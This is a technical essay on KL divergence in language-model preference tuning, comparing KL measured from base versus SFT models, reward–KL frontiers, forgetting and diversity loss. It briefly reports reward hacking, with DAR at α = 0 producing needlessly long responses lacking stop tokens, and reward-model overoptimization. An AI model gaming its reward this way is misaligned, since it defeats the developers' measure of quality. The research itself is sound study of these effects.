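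Yang and colleagues used the same method to study the branching factor. Llama-3-70B, a base model, generated most of each response, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied single words when the larger model's predictions were uncertain. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that low-entropy ways of writing already exist in the base model and a few stylistic words are enough to reach them. This would also help explain why tuning has its largest effect at the start of a response, where they found that the branching factor can drop from 12 to 1.2.

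The method itself may cause part of the fall. It uses the small model exactly where the base model is least certain, replacing a wide choice with a word from a narrower model. A useful control would insert words from another base model at the same positions, or the same number of stylistic words at random positions.

Even so, the result shows that a small KL(π‖b) does not guarantee that π has kept the base model's spread, any more than a small KL from the SFT model does. Suppose b starts one response in 1,000 with an assistant's greeting, and after the greeting its branching factor is 1.2 instead of the usual 4. If π always uses the greeting and then continues exactly as b would, KL(π‖b) is 6.9 nats, all of it from the greeting. But over the next 100 tokens, π has an entropy of only 18 nats, compared with 139 for a typical response from b.

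### Whether KL predicts what tuning destroys

KL might still be a useful measure if it predicted lost abilities in practice. Some of the best evidence comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the decline in a model's older abilities as it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less, although their training had no KL penalty.

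To find out why, the researchers built a small version of the problem. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. It only had to tell odd digits from even ones, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. Many distributions over labels were therefore perfectly accurate, just as many texts can answer a question well.

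KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the classifier forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve fitted to the results of both training methods explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

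A further experiment makes it more likely that the distance itself matters, and not just the training method. The researchers worked out which perfectly accurate labels were closest in KL to the starting classifier, and used them for SFT. The classifier then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The closest accurate distribution is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, the counterpart of b_A above. The researchers prove that policy-gradient training also leads to the closest accurate policy when rewards are 0 or 1, under certain assumptions about the set of policies available. SFT moves the model toward the distribution of its training examples, which may be near the starting model or far from it.

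Shenfeld and colleagues use "base model" to mean an instruction-tuned checkpoint, which corresponds more closely to s than to b. Their results support measuring KL from the starting model to predict losses relative to that model, but do not show that KL from a pretrained model predicts anything better than KL from an SFT model.

Their main measure, KL(start‖π), also reverses the direction of the usual penalty, so it averages over the starting model's responses, not π's. The direction hardly matters in the toy task, where KL(π‖start) has an R² of 0.93, but it can matter a great deal for lost answers, because only KL(start‖π) grows without limit as π stops giving an answer that the starting model gives.

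A model can lose variety in its responses without forgetting how to do a task. The final Think model in the Olmo 3 family solves about as many GSM8K problems in 16 attempts as its base model does, but the embedding distance between its responses is less than a third as large. Testing whether KL predicts this loss of variety would require an experiment like Shenfeld and colleagues', with a measure of variety in place of the benchmark scores.

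### Whether web text is worth matching

Forgetting is plainly harmful, but alignment researchers disagree about whether moving away from the distribution of web text is harmful too. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that fine-tuning should approximate a target distribution chosen in advance, which makes the starting model part of the goal. People who share this view point out that web text contains much human knowledge, reasoning and values, while reward models are imperfect. A model that stays close to web text depends less on the accuracy of the reward model. Closeness to the pretrained distribution is also valuable in itself if the aim is a model that predicts text accurately under some condition.

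Others regard closeness to web text as only an indirect way to get varied output. They think a model that acts on a user's behalf should usually give the answer it rates best, and that randomness has no value in itself. If a user wants ten different drafts, the reward can directly favor drafts that differ from the earlier ones. They still find the KL penalty useful in practice because it keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's change enough for the reward model to remain accurate.

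The disagreement affects what researchers should measure. KL from the base model is close to the right measure for a model meant to predict text, but it is a rough proxy for an assistant meant to offer varied answers. The split of KL into cross-entropy and entropy has already shown that a model can move far from the base model without losing entropy, or lose entropy while staying close.

For most uses of an assistant, the shortcut view seems more convincing. The base model's frequencies reflect what people happened to write, and common answers can be wrong. On TruthfulQA, taking the base model's most common answer out of 16 lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6%. This objection applies to the base model's exact frequencies, but not to the range of answers it can give. For stories and contested questions, the base model remains one of the few available records of what the model could say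 before developers chose examples for it to imitate.

### A protocol for measuring KL from the base model

Researchers will usually have to measure KL(π‖b) separately, since it is not a by-product of training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty altogether, and newer forms of regularization target drift from the distribution that generated the training samples, not from a reference model. The following procedure would avoid most of the problems of format, length and accuracy:

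1. Confirm that s and π descend from b and use the same tokens, and state what training b has had. The Olmo 3 base model, for example, went through an extra stage of 100 billion tokens, called midtraining, after its main pretraining.
2. Sample responses from π in its normal chat template, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. If users see a version with a lower temperature or a cutoff, measure that version too, using its actual probabilities. Do not apply a cutoff to b, because a single excluded token would make the KL infinite.
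3. Score every response under π, s and b. Give b the question in several forms: bare, in a plain-text template, and after different sets of example answers. Report all the results, since the differences between them show how much of the distance depends on the prompt.
4. At each position, calculate the exact KL between the next-token distributions of π and b. Report the running total at fixed lengths, such as 20, 100 and 300 tokens, as well as the total for the whole response. An average per token would hide a large change in the opening words.
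5. Report the stop token separately. When b would begin a new question at that point, count this as stopping too, so that the measurement does not penalize π for using a different marker.
6. From the same samples, calculate KL(π‖s) and the average of log(s/b). Together they add up to KL(π‖b), whichever prompt b received, as long as it is the same one throughout.
7. Where a program can check the answers, separate the change in accuracy from the changes among correct answers, and compare the models on problems that all of them sometimes solve. Elsewhere, report ratings of quality next to the KL.
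8. Measure spread directly in samples from b, s and π, with one metric based on probabilities and one based on meaning. Use the prompts that get b to answer, and cut the responses to equal lengths, because Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer.
9. Look for answers that have disappeared. Collect good responses from b, group them by the kind of answer they give, and check how often π still gives each kind. Scoring the exact wording under π is not enough, because π may express the same idea in different words.

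## Reward–KL frontiers measured from the SFT model and from the base model

Researchers use KL mainly to compare training methods. They run each method at several settings, plot each resulting policy's reward against its divergence from a reference model, and favor the method with the highest reward at a given divergence. The upper edge of such a plot is the reward–KL frontier. Published frontiers almost always use an SFT model as the reference. Some of their rankings would stay the same if divergence were measured from the base model b, and others could reverse, but no published sweep appears to report both distances.

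### Published frontiers from 2022 to 2026

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the quality of responses as a policy moves away from its SFT model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. Its scores labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of KL(π‖s), two formulas fit the results:

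best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − c·d)

PPO: gold score = d·(a − c·log d)

The constants a and c differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2c), so the constants can be used to predict how far optimization can go before it does harm. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

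Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in PPO. At a given KL, a penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The researchers concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different algorithms have optimized, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO peaked at a higher gold score.

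A year later, Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless used a frontier to compare algorithms. The task was to continue the opening of a movie review with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They did 22 training runs across several methods, varying the target KL from 3 to 12 nats for PPO and β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and evaluated each policy after every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

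*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a similar movie-review task to test a version of PPO that spreads the reward over a response's tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. This method earned more reward than ordinary PPO at almost every KL. The paper's plot follows policies during training, and the curve for ordinary PPO doubles back because its KL overshot and then fell. Two checkpoints from the same run could therefore have the same KL but different rewards.

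More recent comparisons have not produced a consistent ranking of methods. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) proposed KLQ, an algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token and derives the policy from those values. On summarization and dialogue, its frontier was almost the same as PPO's, and they attributed most of the remaining differences to noise. An AI judge still preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength, although each comparison used only 32 prompts. If that preference is real, methods with nearly the same frontier can still differ in quality.

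Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the best possible frontier and compared algorithms with it. The calculation starts from the exact solution of the penalized objective, in which the reward of a response is β·log(π*/s) plus a constant. Averaging the reward over π*'s responses, then over the SFT model's, and subtracting gives

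reward gain = β·[ KL(π*‖s) + KL(s‖π*) ].

Samples from s are enough to estimate both the gain and the KL, because weighting them by exp(r/β) gives estimates of averages under π*. The researchers drew 10,000 samples per prompt and varied β to trace the whole curve. When optimization is weak, the formula reduces to roughly √(2σ²·KL), where σ² is the variance of the reward under s. The older rule that reward grows with the square root of KL therefore remains a good approximation near the SFT model, although the researchers present the formula as disproving it.

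In their experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n was on or near the theoretical limit at every KL, while PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. These curves start from what they call the base model, which in both tasks is an SFT checkpoint.

### Two references on one axis

One 2026 frontier puts two different quantities on the same axis. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, introduced a method called DAR that penalizes divergence from two models at once. One is the SFT model s, here a version of Qwen2-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned for each task. The other is π_t, the policy's own most recent version. The penalty is

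β·[ α·KL(π‖s) + (1 − α)·KL(π‖π_t) ],

which is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two models, proportional to s^α·π_t^(1−α). The blend moves along with the policy during training.

For the frontier, He and colleagues set α to 0.1 and plotted DAR against the KL from this blended reference. They plotted PPO, GRPO and another algorithm, RLOO, on the same axis, presumably using KL from the fixed SFT model. If a policy is 20 nats from s and its latest update moved it by 0.1 nats, the weighted sum for DAR would be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 nats. The same policy produced by PPO would appear at 20 nats.

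The researchers conclude that DAR achieves higher rewards with less KL regularization on all three of their datasets. The horizontal positions can't support a claim about distance from the SFT model, since the axis could understate DAR's distance by a factor of nearly ten. The evidence for higher reward doesn't depend on that axis. In head-to-head comparisons with the SFT model, an AI judge preferred DAR's responses 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the best of the other methods. Most of that lead came from summarization, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%, while on harmlessness they scored 85.8% and 85.5%.

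DAR may have scored higher because it moved farther from s. Lowering α, which weakens the pull toward s, increased both performance and response length. At α = 0, responses became unnecessarily long and 8% had no stop token, which He and colleagues describe as reward hacking. Plotting every method's score against KL(π‖s) would show how much of DAR's advantage remains at equal distance from s.

### When a change of axis preserves the ranking

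For a tuned policy π, SFT model s and base model b, KL(π‖b) equals KL(π‖s) plus an SFT term, the average of log(s/b) over π's responses. Switching from the SFT axis to the base axis doesn't change a policy's reward, but shifts its point horizontally by its own SFT term.

If two methods share an SFT model and their policies have equal SFT terms at every KL from it, measuring KL from the base model instead shifts both curves in the same way. A method that earned more reward at every KL still does. Equal SFT terms are most likely when two algorithms produce nearly the same policies. Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO, so the near-tie between KLQ and PPO would probably remain. DPO and PPO also share an optimum in theory, but the gap between their measured frontiers shows that they reached different policies, whose SFT terms could well differ.

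The 2022 result on KL penalties is uncertain for the same reason. At equal KL from s, runs with and without a penalty had the same gold score but different proxy scores, so their policies must have differed and may not have been equally far from b.

Mroueh's limit on reward gains, √(2σ²·KL), applies to the average of any score, including log(s/b), so it also limits how much SFT terms can differ. Suppose log(s/b) has variance σ² across the SFT model's responses, and neither tail is heavier than a normal distribution's. Then a policy k nats from s has an SFT term within √(2σ²k) of KL(s‖b). With a standard deviation of 5 nats and k = 2, that is 10 nats in either direction, so two policies at 2 nats on the SFT axis could be as much as 20 nats apart on the base axis.

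### When the ranking reverses

The eight-answer example can show a reversal if we add a second tuned model, trained from the same SFT model by a method that flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it further:

| | SFT model | Sharper tuned model | Flatter tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first answer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the second answer | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
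| Probability of each of the other six | 0.0167 | 0.0083 | 0.0667 |
| KL from the SFT model (nats) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.331 |
| SFT term (nats) | 1.098 | 1.348 | −0.023 |
| KL from the base model (nats) | 1.098 | 1.377 | 0.308 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

If all eight answers earn the same reward, the two tuned models differ only in KL on the reward–KL plot. The sharper model looks better when KL is measured from the SFT model, because its divergence is less than a tenth of the flatter model's, but the flatter model looks better when KL is measured from the base model, where its divergence is less than a quarter of the sharper model's. The flatter model also keeps nearly three times as many effective answers.

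The reversal can occur even when the two models' average rewards differ. At β = 0.05, the sharper model's lower KL from the SFT model gives it a 0.015 advantage in penalized score, and the flatter model's lower KL from the base model gives it a 0.053 advantage. If the sharper model's average reward were 0.03 higher than the flatter model's, it would have the better penalized score with s as the reference and the worse one with b.

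The flatter model is also close to the target of an existing method, Soft Preference Learning. With equal rewards and α/β = 2, that target is proportional to the square root of the SFT model's probabilities, which gives 0.41 for the first answer, 0.22 for the second and 0.06 for each of the rest. Methods of this kind undo some of the SFT model's narrowing by moving away from it. The resulting KL counts against them on the usual frontier, like any other departure from s. A researcher who chose between methods on that frontier alone would tend to reject those that restore variety, unless they also earned more reward.

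### Different SFT models

When methods start from different SFT models, the zero point on each method's KL axis is a different distribution. Suppose another developer fine-tunes the same base model on broader data, so that its SFT model gives the eight answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.083 for each of the other six. Suppose preference tuning then produces the flatter model from the table. This model keeps much more of the base model's variety than the sharper one does, and their KLs from the base model are 0.308 and 1.377 nats. Measured from their own SFT models, however, their KLs are nearly equal, at 0.026 and 0.029 nats.

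The SFT models account for most of the difference. They are 0.154 and 1.098 nats from the base, so the two frontiers would begin at those values on a shared axis.

Published frontiers start from a wide range of checkpoints:

| Study | Pretrained model | Training before the reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3, 1.2B and 6B | Two passes over InstructGPT demonstrations |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large | Movie reviews, until convergence |
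| Chan and colleagues | GPT-2 | One pass over movie reviews |
| Brown and colleagues | Pythia-1B | SFT for summarization or dialogue |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | Human-written summaries or preferred chat responses |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Pythia-1B and Mistral 7B | Reddit summaries and chat data, respectively |

The two movie-review studies share a task and both plot reward against KL from a reference policy, but their plots are not directly comparable. One reference was trained on reviews until convergence and the other for a single pass, so a KL of 5 nats represents a different amount of change since pretraining in each plot. The studies also use models of different sizes and define reward differently.

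A shared base model solves the problem only when the policies descend from it. Policies trained from GPT-2 and Qwen2 have no common base model, and the two models also tokenize text differently. For pipelines without an SFT stage, such as reinforcement learning applied directly to b, the reported KL is already KL from the base. It belongs on the same axis as the KL(π‖b) of a policy that went through SFT, not that policy's KL(π‖s).

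### Best-of-n on both axes

Best-of-n sampling often looks very efficient on the SFT axis, partly because of the low ceiling on its KL there, which is 1.84 nats for best-of-16. Gao and colleagues treat this ceiling as the exact KL, which is reasonable for long responses that almost never repeat or tie in reward. In the eight-answer example, ties and repeats are common, and the true value depends on which answers the reward model favors:

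| Reward model's ranking | KL from the SFT model (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equal, ties broken at random | 0 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| First answer best | 0.36 | 2.08 | 1.0 |
| Six rare answers best, then the second, then the first | 1.67 | 0.12 | 7.1 |

A researcher who used the ceiling as the KL would plot all three policies at 1.84 nats. Their KL from the base model ranges from 0.12 to 2.08 nats, and the policy farthest from the SFT model is closest to the base.

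The value of n does not cap the KL from the base model b. The 500-token form letter described earlier, which the SFT model writes in one response out of a thousand, has a log(s/b) of 1,000 nats. If the reward model ranks the letter first and all other responses equally, best-of-16 returns it about 1.6% of the time. That policy is only 0.03 nats from the SFT model but about 16 nats from the base. More ordinary cases also lack a cap, because best-of-1 is the SFT model, and its KL from the base, KL(s‖b), does not depend on n.

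The good results for best-of-n in 2026 are therefore about staying close to an SFT model. Researchers could find the ideal frontier from the base model by repeating the calculation of Monteiro Paes and colleagues with samples from b. The policies on that frontier would be proportional to b·exp(r/β), not s·exp(r/β), so a method very close to one frontier could be well below the other.

### Re-plotting an existing sweep

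The closest published measurement may be in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports KL between a base model and versions of it trained on offline data. It uses KL(base‖trained), the reverse of the usual direction, and calculates it on 269 question–answer pairs from logic games. These figures can't be used for the horizontal axis of an ordinary frontier, which needs KL averaged over the trained policy's own responses.

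Obtaining both distances would require no new training, provided that the researchers behind a sweep kept their checkpoints and still have access to b:

1. Gather every checkpoint in the sweep, including those below the original frontier. A policy that looks inefficient on the SFT axis may be on the frontier on the base axis.
2. Estimate each policy's SFT term from its own responses, and add it to the policy's KL from the SFT model.
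3. For best-of-n, average log s − log b over the selected responses only. The probability of a response under best-of-n is hard to calculate, but the SFT term doesn't require it.
4. Plot reward against each distance, using the same reward scores in both plots. Mark s on each, since it is at zero on one axis and at KL(s‖b) on the other.
5. Repeat the whole sweep for several training runs if they exist, and show the variation between them.

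Sampling error could easily hide a reversal. If log(s/b) has a standard deviation of 20 nats across responses, an SFT term estimated from 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.6 nats, and the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.9 nats. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. In a sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues found that both reward and KL varied a lot across five runs when training used the standard KL estimate. Training with their lower-variance estimate gave a better frontier, so a method's position can depend on how its developers estimated KL during training.

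The movie-review task would be a good place to begin. GPT-2-large is public, and a pretrained model can continue the opening of a review without a chat template or example answers. This avoids most of the formatting problems that affect KL from the base model. But fine-tuning on reviews teaches a subject and a style, not instruction-following, so the SFT term might behave differently in an assistant. The Pythia-1B summarization runs would be a natural second test.

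### Reasons to keep the SFT axis

KL from the SFT model is still the better measure for many questions, such as how changing only the preference-tuning algorithm affects the policy. KL from the base model also reflects the SFT stage, which the algorithm did not control and whose effect may be many times larger than the differences between algorithms.

Research on reward-model overoptimization also depends on the SFT axis, because reward models tend to become less reliable as a policy moves away from s. The 2022 formulas use this distance and set the gold score to zero at s. In that study, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL from their own SFT models. This similarity might disappear on the base axis if SFT had moved the two models by different amounts.

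PPO with a KL penalty toward s is designed to maximize reward at a given KL from s. If it did this perfectly and still fell below the ideal frontier from b, the shortfall would come from the choice of reference, and it would be unfair to blame the optimizer. Measuring KL from s therefore tests whether an algorithm achieves its objective, while measuring it from b is more relevant to whether that objective was good for keeping the pretrained model's variety.

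Even when KL is measured from the SFT model, researchers disagree about what extra KL means. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take PPO's large KL as a sign of a structural limitation in current reinforcement learning methods. Gao and colleagues saw a similar gap between PPO and best-of-n but took it as a reason not to compare algorithms by KL. In their experiments, PPO reached the higher peak in gold reward. The SFT term would add useful evidence. If it falls as PPO's KL from s grows, some of the extra movement is toward responses that SFT had made less likely. If it rises, PPO is reinforcing the changes that SFT made, and its KL from the base model is growing even faster than its KL from s.

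## Experiments that change the penalty, the reference or the SFT stage

Developers who want the preference-tuned model π to keep more of the base model's spread can change the strength of the KL penalty, the reference model, or the SFT stage. Researchers have tried all three, usually for other reasons, and most of their experiments leave out the base model b. The most direct evidence comes from the SFT stage, where a different loss function kept stories about as varied in wording as the base model's.

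### Penalty strength

In theory, a large enough β should bring a tuned model's spread back to that of its SFT model s, because the optimum, s reweighted by exp(r/β), approaches s as β grows. Two groups varied β while using PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and got opposite results. As β rose, summaries of the same post became less varied in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) but more varied in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025).

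| | Kirk and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | LLaMA 7B | Gemma-2B |
| Values of β | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.05, 0.075 |
| Sample for measuring variety | 16 summaries of each of 500 posts | 10 summaries of each of 2,000 posts |
| Effect of a larger β on variety | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of a larger β on quality | Generally lower (GPT-4 as judge) | Lower (reward model) |

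The two sweeps share only one value of β. Both results could hold if variety rises between 0.05 and 0.075 and falls again before 0.5. The fall would still be puzzling, because Kirk and colleagues' SFT model was much more varied than their tuned model at β = 0.05, both in its phrases and in sentence-embedding distance. If training reaches the optimum, a large enough β must restore that variety. If the rewards of the SFT model's summaries are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 1.0 is only half a nat from s.

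The low variety at high β therefore probably came from the training process rather than the objective. Kirk and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, which gives the correct gradient on average, but each update depends on log-ratios from a limited sample of responses. Their version of PPO also rescales the learning signal to a standard size, so at β = 1.0 noise in the log-ratios could make up much of that signal. Random reinforcement tends to narrow a model, because in the next round the model is more likely to sample whatever happened to be reinforced. Kirk and colleagues report a single learning rate for these models, so they may not have retuned training for each β.

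Chance could also explain the disagreement. Neither group reports repeated training runs for its sweep, and Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β can end at quite different KL values. Recording KL(π‖s) for every run would help. If the runs at β = 1.0 ended far from s, the optimizer failed to enforce the penalty; if they ended close to s, tuning removed variety with very little increase in KL, as in the eight-answer example.

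Even a well-run sweep of this kind shows only how much of the SFT model's spread π keeps. The same limit applies to Kirk and colleagues' main finding, that RLHF substantially reduces variety compared with SFT, because they did not measure the spread of the pretrained LLaMA 7B. In initial tests on instruction-following models from the AlpacaFarm project, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between the SFT and RLHF versions. They suspected that the reason was their metrics, which work best on short outputs. But the AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained on the responses of a single model, text-davinci-003, and may already have been so narrow that RLHF had little variety left to remove. The Think line of Olmo 3 followed that pattern. Measuring the base model would help to separate the two explanations.

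For DPO, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a finer range of β on two 7B SFT models, one built on Mistral and the other, Tülu 2, on Llama 2. They measured quality but not variety. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own and the score corrects for length:

| β | Mistral SFT model | Tülu 2 |
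|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate text |

The best values, 0.01 and 0.02, are well below the 0.1 that earlier developers used with the same two models, and close to the point where training breaks down. As β fell, a small set of tokens changed enormously in probability, and some became about 22,000 times less likely on average. Among common tokens, the stop token lost the most probability, and responses grew longer. Some of the extra KL at low β may therefore come from where responses end rather than what they contain.

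### Rewarding novelty directly

Sun and colleagues varied β only as a check on their main proposal, which adds a curiosity bonus to the reward. A small network learns to predict the model's next internal state from its current state and the token it chooses. When the prediction is poor, the model receives a bonus, but only if the token was not the most likely one. The bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict that kind of text.

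The summarization experiment compared four models after SFT, after ordinary RLHF and after RLHF with the bonus. The bonus recovered 8% to 51% of the distinct phrases that ordinary RLHF had removed, but only 6% to 18% of the embedding distance, so most of the recovered variety was evidently in wording. Reward stayed the same or rose slightly. On general instructions, three of the four models ended with more distinct phrases than their SFT versions, but all four ended with a smaller embedding distance. A direct bonus can therefore take a model past its SFT checkpoint on some metrics. Without the base models' scores, it is unclear whether the extra phrases restore variety from the pretrained model or are new.

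### Changing or removing the reference in DPO

Removing the reference model from DPO is equivalent to using a uniform one. Liu and colleagues prove that if the loss compares log π(y|x) directly, without subtracting the reference's log-probability, training maximizes

E_π[ r ] + β·H(π).

KL from a uniform distribution is a constant minus H(π), so this objective penalizes divergence from a model that assigns every string the same probability. That reference has no bias toward the SFT model's most probable answers, but it also has none toward fluent text.

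In practice, the version without a reference did worse than DPO. Starting from the Mistral SFT model, it scored 12.8 at its best setting, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its responses averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. Another variant, which used the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt as its reference, scored 13.6. ORPO, a published method that needs no reference model, had scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. ORPO had looked better than DPO in an earlier comparison that trained DPO at β = 0.1, but DPO scored higher with a well-chosen β.

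Liu and colleagues also replaced the reference with stronger models. The table shows the best AlpacaEval 2 score over all values of β:

| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT model | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference model helped only when it came from the same family as the model being trained. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two need similar architectures or pretraining data. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four pairings, and the gain for Tülu 2 was only 0.7 points.

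The larger gain may be a form of imitation. With either helpful reference, the best β was 1.0, about 50 to 100 times the best value when each model was its own reference. At β = 1.0, DPO updates π strongly on a pair of responses until π's log-probability gap between them exceeds the reference's gap by a few nats, and then almost stops, so the reference largely sets the gap that π is trained toward. The Mistral model's final score of 20.3 was just below its reference's own score of 20.6.

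If this is right, the results can't be used to predict what would happen with b as the reference. The base model is from the same family as s but is much worse at following instructions, so imitating it would not help π follow them. Also, when π begins as s and the reference is b, the implicit reward starts at β·log(s/b) instead of zero. Training would therefore give less weight to pairs where SFT had already favored the preferred response, and more to pairs where it had favored the rejected one.

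Apart from the 2019 experiments, the only precedent for a pretrained reference comes from work on InstructGPT. While trying to prevent losses on public benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned reference with GPT-3 itself. They reported results similar to those from increasing β, which had lowered reward without fully restoring reading-comprehension scores. This is some evidence that a pretrained reference does not prevent forgetting. They judged the change by reward and benchmark accuracy, so their results don't show whether it would make responses more varied.

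### Aligning a model before distilling it

Evidence that a narrow reference limits later learning comes mainly from work on distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. Cha and Cho argue that developers should tune the larger model on preferences before distilling it, because distillation tends to drop rare behaviors that the small model then struggles to relearn. The small model rarely samples these behaviors, so the reward model rarely scores them. When they do appear, the KL penalty discourages making them more common.

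The sampling problem is probably more serious at usual settings. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten incurs a penalty of β·log(100,000), which is 0.58 units of reward at β = 0.05. A clear preference can outweigh this penalty, but only if the policy samples the answer.

If π begins as the reference, the two log-ratios in DPO cancel for every pair, so the gradient starts at half its maximum size, however rare the preferred response is. Cha and Cho's argument that the gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response a tiny probability therefore does not hold at the start of training. The gradient becomes small only after π has greatly raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If that ratio rises from a millionth to 1, the gradient keeps 40% of its initial size at β = 0.1 but almost disappears at β = 1.0.

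Their first experiment used two-dimensional distributions instead of language. The true distribution had eight clusters, of which the larger model covered six and the distilled model covered three or four. The reward favored one cluster. Before any tuning, the larger model produced more than twice as many samples with nearly the maximum reward as the distilled model that covered three clusters. Over 20 runs per setting, tuning before distilling gave higher and more consistent rewards with PPO, GRPO and DPO.

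The second experiment, on the SmolLM2 family of language models, is less conclusive. Tuning a 360-million-parameter model and then distilling it to 135 million gave higher reward than distilling first. But the distill-first pipeline tuned the smaller model, so capacity may explain part of the difference. In addition, the target was a version of the 360-million model distilled at a low temperature, which concentrates on common outputs, so the reward did not measure whether a model could recover a rare behavior.

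In this experiment, the researchers measured coverage of the pretrained SmolLM2-1.7B by sampling text from it and averaging the log-probability that each final model gave that text. Apart from a constant, this average is the negative of KL(pretrained‖tuned), the direction that heavily penalizes a tuned model for losing answers the pretrained model gives. Tuning before distilling gave better coverage with PPO, while distilling first gave slightly better coverage but lower reward with DPO. A broad reference helped the model reach the target in both cases, but did not guarantee a broader final model. SFT also narrows models, so the same sampling problem should arise there, but neither experiment compares a broad SFT model with a narrow one.

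### References that move during training

A developer can also replace the reference during training with the policy's latest version. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gorbatovski and colleagues from 2024 in which this improved DPO's performance. Such resets make it easy to underestimate how far the model has moved. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum and the next round uses that optimum as its reference. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

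s·exp(k·r/β),

which is the optimum for a single round with penalty strength β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 amount to one round at 0.01.

In the eight-answer example, the first round of preference tuning moves the model 0.029 nats from s. Repeating the same reweighting gives:

| Round | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the SFT model (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) | Effective number of answers |
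|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 1.377 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.087 | 1.587 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.241 | 1.913 | 1.2 |

The KL from the latest reference shrinks each round, so a training log would seem to show the model settling down while its remaining variety disappears. Adding up the KL from the five steps doesn't fix this, because the total is only 0.070 nats. If rewards are normally distributed under s, the KL from s grows with the square of the number of rounds, so ten steps of 1 nat each put the policy 100 nats from s.

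The usual pipeline already contains one such reset, because SFT moves the model from b to s and the KL measurement then starts again from zero.

Keeping a fixed reference alongside the moving one limits the drift. If a penalty with coefficient β puts weight α on the SFT model and 1 − α on the latest policy, as in DAR, repeated updates converge to the optimum for a penalty with coefficient αβ and the SFT model as the only reference. With α = 0.1, the SFT model still constrains the policy, but the effective coefficient is only a tenth of β.

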